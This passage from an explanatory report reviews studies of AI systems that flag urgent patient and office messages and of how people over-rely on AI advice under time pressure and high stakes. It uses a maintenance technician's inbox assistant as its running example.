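The two controller rows describe the same controller and show how much a threshold can reduce the number of hazards caught. The developers trained it with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. It caught 154 hazards when it acted to maximise its reward, but only four when it used a threshold that the developers had tuned for high sensitivity. They had set the thresholds on a separate batch of messages from the same service, and the probabilities were poorly calibrated on the test messages.

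Before the test, Basu and colleagues decided that a tool should have at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to work without a physician. They based this standard on the trial of an automated system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which exceeded 80% on both. The standard isn't especially demanding for messages. A tool that just met it would still miss 16 or 17 hazards in every 1,000 messages, and nearly three-quarters of its alerts would be false.

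None of the thirteen configurations met the standard, nor did any of the 217 ways of pooling their outputs or the 156 two-stage combinations. Raising an alert when at least three of the thirteen flagged a message gave the best balance, with 68.5% sensitivity and 57.5% specificity. Pooling helps most when tools make different mistakes, but Claude had already flagged nearly every message that Gemini flagged, so adding Gemini gained almost nothing.

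### Adding a clinician

Basu and colleagues also set an easier target of catching at least 80% of hazards, with a clinician reading every flagged message and no limit on false alarms. They highlight two workflows that met it.

One uses the word-frequency classifier with a higher threshold than in the table. Of every 1,000 messages, it sends 729 to a clinician and misses 12 of the 82 or so hazards. Its precision is 70.5 ÷ 729, or 9.7%. Picking 729 messages at random would give a precision of 8.2% and miss about 22 hazards, so the classifier finds about ten more. Even that may be optimistic, because the team seems to have found this threshold by searching the test messages, although the paper also says that no threshold was chosen that way.

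In the other workflow, a clinician reads any message that at least two of the thirteen configurations flag. This sends 878 of every 1,000 messages to the clinician and misses 5 hazards, while choosing 878 at random would miss about 10. Basu and colleagues suggest that messages with seven or more flags could be escalated without review. The test had 120 such messages, and only 30 were hazards.

The first workflow spares clinicians from reading 259 ordinary messages per 1,000 but misses 12 hazards, which is about 22 ordinary messages spared for each hazard missed. The second spares them about 23 for each hazard missed. By the rule in the previous section, the first is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 22 times as bad as a needless read, and the second only if it is less than about 23 times as bad. The controller's developers put the ratio at 25, and on that figure a clinic would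 do slightly better to read everything.

Basu and colleagues compare the first workflow to mammography, where a biopsy confirms the result of a sensitive screen. The comparison is too favourable, since a programme that sent 73% of women for a biopsy would do little screening. The tools might still help a clinic decide which messages to read first, provided that someone reads the rest.

The study has several limitations. Physicians judged which messages were hazards, but nobody checked what happened to the patients afterwards, so some of the 112 hazards that GPT-5.5 missed may have led to no harm. Each tool saw only a single message and could not ask questions, whereas a nurse who received a vague complaint would probably call the patient back. The patients also visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid generally do, so their messages may not be typical.

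The language models had no training for the task and ran with one safety prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the study cannot show how those would do. Training for the task may well help. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) treats triage as a series of choices about which of two patient messages is more urgent. Small models trained to make this choice sorted an inbox better than untrained models of the same size, by 15 or 16 points on the paper's measures. A good ranking would suit a clinic that reads every message, but it does not determine when a message is urgent enough to interrupt someone. Training also does not guarantee better results, since the trained tools in the Medicaid study did no better overall than the untrained language models.

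### Why other tests give much higher figures

The same models did far better on 41 scenarios that physicians had written, which contained 27 hazards. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81%. With labelled examples in the prompt, both models caught them all, but on the real messages the examples lowered both models' sensitivity. The sample of hazards is small, but a gap between 85% and 32% is much too wide to be chance.

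Basu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to language. The real messages were simpler and more colloquial, which probably explains part of it. They also cite abbreviations and unstated context, but by their own count the scripted scenarios had more of both. Another likely reason is that physicians writing test emergencies already know the diagnosis and include the symptoms that point to it, while patients write about whatever is bothering them.

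In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 correctly sorted 140 of 150 simulated messages to a kidney clinic (93%) by urgency. Two nephrologists had written the messages to depict clear situations, 50 of them emergencies, 50 urgent and 50 non-urgent. GPT-4 again sorted 140 correctly when the team repeated the test two weeks later. Every error was off by one level.

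That 93% doesn't show that the older model is better than GPT-5.5, which scored 32%, because the two figures measure different things. The 93% is accuracy over three classes of equal size, and the 32% is sensitivity to a rare class. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 3 of the 165 hazards in the Medicaid messages but still had an accuracy of 91%, because it flagged almost none of the ordinary messages. A tool that called every kidney message non-urgent would have an accuracy of only 33%.

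Sensitivity to emergencies is a fairer comparison. GPT-4's sensitivity was 92% in the first round and 98% in the second, still far above that of any language model on the Medicaid messages. But the messages and the definition of "urgent" also differed between the studies, as did the models.

Testing on equal numbers of emergencies and other messages also makes precision look higher than it would be where emergencies are rarer. In the first round, GPT-4 rated 3 of the 100 other messages as emergencies. With that rate and its 92% sensitivity, about 38% of its emergency alerts would be right in an inbox where 2% of messages were emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports the same problem with its own result. The six models it tested averaged 89% accuracy, but half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a tool that sent everyone to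 hospital would have scored 50%.

GPT-4 did less well on real messages. In *Triage of Patient Messages Sent to the Eye Clinic* (2025), Alsumait, Deshmukh and colleagues gave it 139 messages patients sent to one clinic. It agreed with a trainee ophthalmologist about the urgency of 60% of them. It rated 33% as more urgent than the trainee did and 6.5% (nine messages) as less urgent.

The researchers judged that three of those nine could have led to harm. They describe a man with shingles on his face and worsening sight. The trainee wanted to see him within 72 hours, while GPT-4 suggested one to two weeks. The shingles had reached his eye. They also describe a woman with a floater in her vision, whom the trainee wanted to see the same day. GPT-4 again suggested one to two weeks. The examination found a usually harmless change in the gel of the eye, but the trainee was still right to want an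 early look because a floater can also mean a torn retina. Counting only bad outcomes would therefore be unfair to a cautious reader. Counting only agreement also has a limitation, because the result depends on whose judgement sets the standard, and here it was mostly one trainee's.

Differing definitions also make error rates hard to compare. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of under-triage (rating a case as less urgent than it is) from 2% to 17%. The lowest figure may reflect a narrower definition that counts only errors that could do harm.

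### Which emergencies the models miss

An average also hides which cases a system gets wrong. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched to the public in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and obtained 960 responses by varying details such as the patient's sex or a remark from a friend. In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

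That figure covers only two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged in a further 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. Across all six conditions, the rate was 17%. Both percentages depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is a general error rate.

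Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing. In one asthma response, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it, noting among other things that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Maintenance messages can also depend on how a fault is developing. A message that a bearing is five degrees warmer than yesterday may be urgent only because the temperature is likely to keep rising, even if it is still within limits today.

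Other details in a message can also change the result. In cases where two levels of urgency were defensible, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of responses that changed level from 3% to 13%. Most of the changed responses were still clinically acceptable, and only about half moved towards less urgent care. In another case, about a man with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case included only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk. People at work also add reassuring details, as in "probably nothing, but pump 3 feels hot".

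Small samples make it hard to know how common such failures are. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* reports that one system handled 12 of 14 life-threatening problems correctly (86%), but the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 96%. The two it mishandled were a possible blood clot in a leg and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm.

### A detector that shortened waits

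Some narrower systems have worked well in daily use. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, built a detector for a large American online mental-health provider. It looks for patients' chat messages about suicide, killing someone, self-injury or domestic violence. A filter first keeps only messages that contain a phrase from a list compiled by experts. A simple statistical classifier then scores these, and any message with an estimated probability above 1% goes to a team of crisis specialists.

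In October 2022 the detector processed about 102,000 messages, of which about 0.5% were crisis messages. Two-thirds of its alerts were correct. The reported specificity of 97% covers only the 9,795 messages that passed the phrase filter, 5.4% of which were crisis messages. Over all messages, specificity was above 99% every day. If it had been 97%, only about 15% of alerts would have been correct.

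In an earlier test, the same detector had a specificity of 12%. Many of the ordinary messages in that test came from the week before a patient's crisis, when someone who is not yet in danger may already sound desperate. In daily use, far more of the messages were routine, such as thank-you notes. Testing on hard cases can therefore badly understate how useful a detector is. This may also apply to the Medicaid study, which removed routine messages and so left the tools with messages that were harder to classify than those in a full inbox. However, a smaller share of the messages in a full inbox would be urgent, so precision might not improve.

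The paper is less clear about how many crises the detector missed. Its table of messages shows 28 crises that the phrase filter set aside, but its error analysis lists only 4. The whole system caught about 93% of crises if 28 is correct and about 97% if 4 is correct.

The median wait between a patient sending a crisis message and a specialist assessing it was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the detector was introduced, the provider's internal analysis put the average response time for chat messages at over nine hours. The comparison is between a median and an average, and there was no control group, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of the fall from hours to minutes. Specialists typically responded within about a minute of an alert, so the result also depended on having people ready to act. Staff still reviewed messages the detector did not flag, so a crisis message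 it missed could still get a response, but a slower one.

A list of phrases worked here, although the keyword rules in the Medicaid study caught only 6% of hazards. The filter could be broad because a classifier came after it. The filter also had a narrower target. People in these kinds of crisis often use recognisable phrases, whereas the Medicaid hazards fell into about 20 categories, from overdoses to problems in pregnancy.

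According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, the Southern California Permanente Medical Group studied a broader message sorter on more than 3 million messages. The sorter was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for the urgency ratings that patients gave their own messages. Replies to the most serious messages took 5 hours, down from 22, but the group also set up a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, so the sorter may account for only part of the improvement.

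### How far this carries over to office mail

The 0.9 correlation from Horvitz's team is a weak guide to how well systems recognise urgent office email, because it does not show how many urgent messages the system missed. The medical results at least suggest what makes urgent messages easier or harder to recognise. Much office mail is obviously routine, which should improve specificity. But the urgency of a work message often depends on facts outside it, such as which pump cools the furnace or who is on shift tonight.

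The definition of "urgent" probably matters most. If the technician wants alerts about overheating equipment, his assistant's task is much like the crisis detector's. If he tells it to flag "anything important", the task is closer to the Medicaid test, and he should expect many more errors. Either way, he should check a sample of his own messages, including those the assistant didn't flag.

The patients in these studies had little reason to deceive anyone, but office mail can also come from fraudsters posing as suppliers. A false demand for payment by the end of the day can contain the same cues as a real emergency: a deadline, a request for action and perhaps a senior manager's name. PRIORITIES and Outlook's Copilot both use such cues. An assistant that relies on them could mark a scam as urgent, and the reader might take that as a sign that the message is genuine.

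None of the figures in this section measure that risk, because judging how urgent a message would be if true is a different task from judging whether it is true. An ordinary false alarm wastes a few minutes of the technician's time, but a fake invoice paid in a hurry can cost the company the full amount. Checks on the sender and the payment details should therefore not depend on how urgent the assistant rates the message.

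## Do people follow wrong advice more often when time is short?

People often follow wrong advice even when nobody is hurrying them. Experiments on whether time pressure makes this worse have had mixed results. The clearest increase was among people who saw the system's recommendation before forming their own view. The technician is in the same position when the assistant tells him to shut down pump 3.

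### Wrong advice without a rush

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20.

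Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the gap on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. Some physicians who saw wrong advice would have misdiagnosed the case anyway, and good advice might have prevented those errors. The gap therefore includes both the harm from bad advice and the missed benefit of good advice, but only the harm is over-reliance. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it.

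Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they divide by a different total. In a trial of AI help with reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 12 harmful adoptions of wrong AI output in 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, and the rate among them was 10%. A more accurate assistant lowers the first rate by giving people fewer wrong recommendations to follow, even if they get no better at catching them. The second kind of rate is the relevant one when the technician is looking at a wrong recommendation.

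### The same puzzles with and without timers

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). They asked people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules depended on an intermediate condition, such as low blood pressure, which participants had to work out from another rule. One medicine was best, another was correct but addressed fewer symptoms, and the rest were wrong.

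The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best answer earned half a point, so the AI's accuracy was 0.70. Some participants saw its recommendation, with a short explanation, alongside the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group had no AI.

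Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when it had not chosen the best medicine. This is a fairly harsh measure because it counts people who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

The study used two on-screen timers to create time pressure. One counted down the whole session. The other gave participants 60 seconds for each alien and turned orange, then red, as it ran out, but they could keep working after the 60 seconds were up.

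In the first experiment, 159 people each worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Among those who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13; if timers had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time).

But people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed, so many of the untimed blocks seem not to have shown how unhurried people behave. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 new participants worked for a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none. Without timers, people who saw the advice first took 76 seconds per alien, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed blocks of the first experiment.

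| Second experiment | Over-reliance: no timers | Over-reliance: timers | Seconds per alien: no timers | Seconds per alien: timers | Accuracy: no timers | Accuracy: timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 77% | 74% |
| Advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 79% | 76% |
| Random mix | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 | 73% | 73% |

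This time, when people saw the advice first, over-reliance rose by 18 points, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008). The size of the effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 7 to 29 points based on the standard errors. When the advice came after a first answer, over-reliance rose by 8 points, which Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. It fell slightly in the mixed group.

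The second experiment better tests how time pressure affects someone who was not already rushing. The first raises the practical worry that a technician who has rushed through a busy morning might keep accepting recommendations at the same pace during a quiet afternoon. Five-minute blocks are too short to show how long such a habit would last.

Over-reliance increased, but results did not get much worse. Without AI, the timers cut accuracy by 15 percentage points. When people saw the advice first, the timers cut accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and people worked nearly twice as fast. At that pace and accuracy, they would score about 12 points in 20 minutes without timers and 22 with them. Relying on an adviser that was usually right worked well here because the only penalty for giving an alien the wrong prescription was a missed point.

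The technician's mistakes cost more. In the earlier example, one shutdown recommendation in ten is wrong, a needless shutdown costs $30,000 and damage costs $200 a minute. If hurrying raised the share of wrong recommendations he follows from 41% to 59%, every 100 recommendations would lead to 1.8 more needless shutdowns, costing $54,000. Saving a minute on each of the 90 correct recommendations would prevent $18,000 of damage, so hurrying would pay only if it saved more than three minutes per recommendation. The two percentages come from a game about aliens, so this calculation only illustrates the trade-off.

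### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals doing their own job might behave differently from people solving unfamiliar puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts did a routine task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image. They judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

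Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates in each case).

The identical counts are weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a true increase of about four percentage points, which would be a relative increase of more than 50%.

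The 7% may overstate over-reliance because no group repeated the task without AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary widely, so some experts might have changed theirs anyway. The figure could also be too low, since the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right. The rate among wrong recommendations must be higher than 7%, but the paper doesn't report it.

The experts also corrected 29 wrong judgments after seeing correct advice. Switching answers to match the AI on the 25% question therefore did slightly more harm than good. Their average error still fell, from about 14 percentage points without AI to about 12 with it.

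Time pressure appeared to make the errors larger. When wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and with only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, it could well be due to chance.

Their evidence on reliance is stronger. For each image, they calculated how far the expert had moved towards the AI's estimate:

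reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − own|)

Suppose an expert alone estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The expert has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so reliance is 0.5. Ignoring the AI gives 0, and adopting its estimate gives 1. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise (p = 0.017).

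In the example, raising reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%. Both estimates are above 25%, so the error grows but the number of overturned judgments stays the same. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that greater reliance explains the larger errors, but it can explain only part of the difference. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports reliance in the overturned cases of 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. If the AI and the expert were 40 points apart, that shift would add less than 3 points to the error, while the observed difference was more than 8.

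### Which answer comes first

One explanation for increased reliance is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) treats the AI's answer as the anchor. A person starts there and adjusts as they think of reasons to disagree. Adjusting takes time and effort, so someone in a hurry may stop too soon.

They tested this in two online studies in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI. They used what they learned about timing in the first study to decide how long people should get in the second. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the results, people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's answer. People who knew something relevant to the task also moved further from that answer, according to Rosbach and colleagues.

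Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found an apparently opposite effect, with participants more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make a final decision. But these participants had given their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they generally stuck to it. They may have been anchored to their own answer, in which case a shorter deadline would leave them closer to it.

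The two findings fit together if people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer came first. This would also help explain why over-reliance in the alien experiment rose more when advice came first than when it came second. But it isn't the whole explanation. If it were, over-reliance should have fallen when advice came second, but it rose by 8 points. Cao and colleagues also varied how long people could study the problem before their first answer, and the effect depended on the task.

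The timing of AI advice can affect how much people defer to it, even without time pressure. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

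People who tend to over-rely on advice may gain the most from answering before they see it. Under time pressure, the more reliant half of Swaroop and colleagues' participants were 55% accurate on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% accurate when they saw it after giving an initial answer. The less reliant half did about equally well either way and worked faster with advice first. The researchers looked for these patterns after the experiment, so another study would need to confirm them.

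Earlier studies disagree about whether people rely more on automation when time is short, and anchoring may not settle the question. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008) for greater dependence under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) for less reliance when time is critical. The 2008 paper is titled *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure*, so the extra dependence seems to have helped. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task, which is reasonable but doesn't predict the effect on a new task.

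### When more is at stake

Urgent messages often involve higher stakes as well as less time. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. In the study, 52 people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 images alone and then the same images with an AI that was right about 28 of them.

For 24 participants, the disease was mild and a bonus of £1.50 depended on their accuracy. For the other 28, the disease was life-threatening, a warning appeared on the screen and the bonus was £4.50. The higher-stakes group spent longer on each AI-supported diagnosis but over-relied on the AI more. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

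Johnson also used two measures that distinguish useful reliance from harmful reliance. Both cover only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the AI was right and the person was initially wrong.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

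Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A good overseer would score high on both. The 29 corrected and 38 overturned judgments in the pathology experiment are counts of the same two kinds of switch, but RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from them without the totals.

In Johnson's experiment, the median RAIR was 0.61 with low stakes and 0.67 with high stakes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.51). The median RSR was 0.42 with low stakes and 0.33 with high stakes. This difference just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.054), so it at most suggests that higher stakes made people abandon more correct answers. Even with low stakes, the typical participant gave up more than half of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

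Whether a little extra deference does harm depends on who is usually right when the technician and his assistant disagree. Suppose they disagree 30 times and the assistant is right in 20. At the low-stakes medians, the technician would correct about 12 mistakes and make about 6 new ones. At the high-stakes medians, he would correct about 13 and make about 7, so the net gain is nearly the same. If the assistant were right in only 10, the technician would make more new mistakes than he corrected at either level, and the net loss would be somewhat larger at high stakes.

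Johnson also examined how long people took over each decision. At low stakes, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that a person would keep a correct answer against wrong advice. At high stakes, the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference. Johnson describes this as people deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, which seems to overstate the estimates. Still, the result suggests that giving people more time may not be enough to stop them following wrong advice when the consequences look serious.

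The participants also may not have felt that the stakes were different, since both groups gave the importance of their diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5. The story, the warning and the bonus all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

### Checking the advice and knowing the job

Time pressure probably matters most when it leaves too little time to check the recommendation. If the technician needs ten minutes to walk to the pump and look at it, he can still check when his time is cut from 30 minutes to 15, but not when it is cut from 12 minutes to 8. He must then accept or reject the recommendation without seeing the pump.

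This might explain some of the difference between the alien and pathology experiments. Participants with advice on the screen spent 76 seconds on an alien without a timer and 41 seconds with one, so they may well have skipped some of the rules when timed. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance because counting them takes too long, so a ten-second limit may have prevented little checking. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Swaroop and colleagues used easy and hard puzzles, but they analysed the difference only for people under time pressure.

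Experience reduces reliance on AI but doesn't eliminate over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

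Reliance also fell with experience in the pathology experiment, where Rosbach and colleagues grouped the experts into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15. It fell by about 0.06 with each band, so the difference between the least and most experienced was about 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown. In a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found automation bias far less likely among residents with more training, but the study had only 20 participants.

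Rosbach and colleagues point out that relying less on AI is a disadvantage when the AI is right. They also examined experience and time pressure separately, so their results don't show whether experienced people resist the pressure of a countdown better than novices.

Some people seem to rely more on AI than others even when nobody in the group has any experience. In the alien experiment, Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely on the AI in the second half of the session from how they behaved in the first half. Standard personality questions predicted over-reliance poorly. An employer would therefore learn more from watching how people handle wrong recommendations than from asking about their personalities.

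### The missing test of an "urgent" label

These experiments change the time available or the stakes. None tests the effect of an "urgent" label alone. Johnson's high-stakes screen comes closest, but its warning was about a dangerous disease and came with a larger bonus.

A label could affect the technician differently from a countdown. He can see how much time is left on a timer, whereas the label is only the system's estimate. A single fault can also make both the label and the recommendation wrong. If a broken sensor reports that pump 3 is hot, the assistant may label the message urgent and recommend a shutdown, and the technician might take the label as support for the recommendation. But the label could also make him more alert and more likely to look at the pump.

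Labels that show how far to trust advice can change how well people use it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. An urgent label shows only how quickly to act, so it could just as easily reduce checking as increase it.

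A direct test would present the same recommendations, some of them wrong, with and without the label. It should vary the real deadline independently, to distinguish the effect of the label from the effect of having less time. Each condition should use different people, because the hurry carried over in the first alien experiment. If participants recorded a view before seeing the advice, the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR, but asking for that view might itself reduce over-reliance. Recording it in an earlier session, as Rosbach and Johnson did, would partly avoid this problem.

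The test would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a label's effect. This assumes that the label has half the effect that the timers had on people who saw advice first, and that results vary as much from person to person.

The test setting should also resemble work more closely. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually hurry because they have many specimens to assess, not because each one has a countdown. The technician also has other jobs waiting, and earlier research found that people monitor automation less closely when they have several tasks to attend to. A test with only one task could miss that effect. If every recommendation in the test comes from the assistant, the test also can't show how people handle faults that the assistant never flagged.

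## Why do people ignore urgent alerts, and what happens to messages that get none?

People in the last section's experiments often followed advice they should have rejected. Doctors in hospitals dismiss most drug alerts, so the problem there seems to be the opposite. The technician could make either mistake with a message the assistant marks as urgent. He could also overlook an urgent message because the assistant left it unmarked.

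### Acting on an alert and trusting silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, which is not acting when it gives none. The last section used "reliance" more broadly, to mean following an AI's advice in general. The technician complies if he goes to pump 3 because of an alert, and he relies if he skips his usual round because no alert has come. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe behaviour rather than attitude. A technician who skips the round because he is too busy is relying on the assistant even if he doesn't trust it.

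Compliance should depend on precision, the chance that an alert is real, while reliance should depend on how many unmarked messages are urgent. At the middle threshold in the earlier table, the maintenance inbox gets 18 correct alerts and 49 false alarms a day, and 2 of the 933 unmarked messages are urgent.

Doubling the false alarms to 98 cuts precision from 27% to 16%, so the technician has less reason to leave his other work for each alert. He can still trust the absence of an alert about as much as before, since 2 of the 884 unmarked messages are urgent. If the false alarms instead stay at 49 and the misses rise from 2 to 6, precision falls only to 22%. But an unmarked message is then three times as likely to be urgent, so he has more reason to check the unmarked messages himself.

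Even at 16% precision, an alert is worth an interruption, because with the costs used earlier it only needs more than a 2.4% chance of being right. But people who have had many false alarms often respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are independent. Their 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half the trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key. One group had no help, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. For a third group, the alarm caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. For the last group, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew which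 kind of error to expect.

Missed faults did not reduce compliance with the alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone version took 1.69 seconds to respond to real alarms, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an alarm took to notice similar faults. They seem to have checked the gauge before believing the alarm.

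Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well the students tracked the target in the seconds before any fault or alarm, since someone who trusts the alarm's silence can concentrate on the joystick. The average tracking error was no more than 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none, 182 with the miss-prone alarm, and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, even though that alarm never missed a fault and its silence could be trusted. False alarms therefore weakened both responses, while misses weakened only reliance.

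One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. This is even more true of an inbox, where the technician sees every false alarm immediately but may not discover a missed message for days, if ever. He may therefore judge the assistant almost entirely by its false alarms.

The experiment was small, and its alarms were wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate at work. Other studies have found a weaker link between false alarm rates and compliance. Participants in the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) ignored false-alarm-prone warnings whether reliability was high or low, and some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found a benefit, because people who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

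### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested alerts on professionals doing urgent work in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. From September 2018 to December 2019, a machine-learning model analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated, second by second, the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a prominent alert on the main screen or suppressed it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately.

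The main comparison covers 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model caught more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did (85.0% versus 77.5%).

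Part of the explanation is that the model and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same arrests, so the alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial doesn't show that the alerts were useless.

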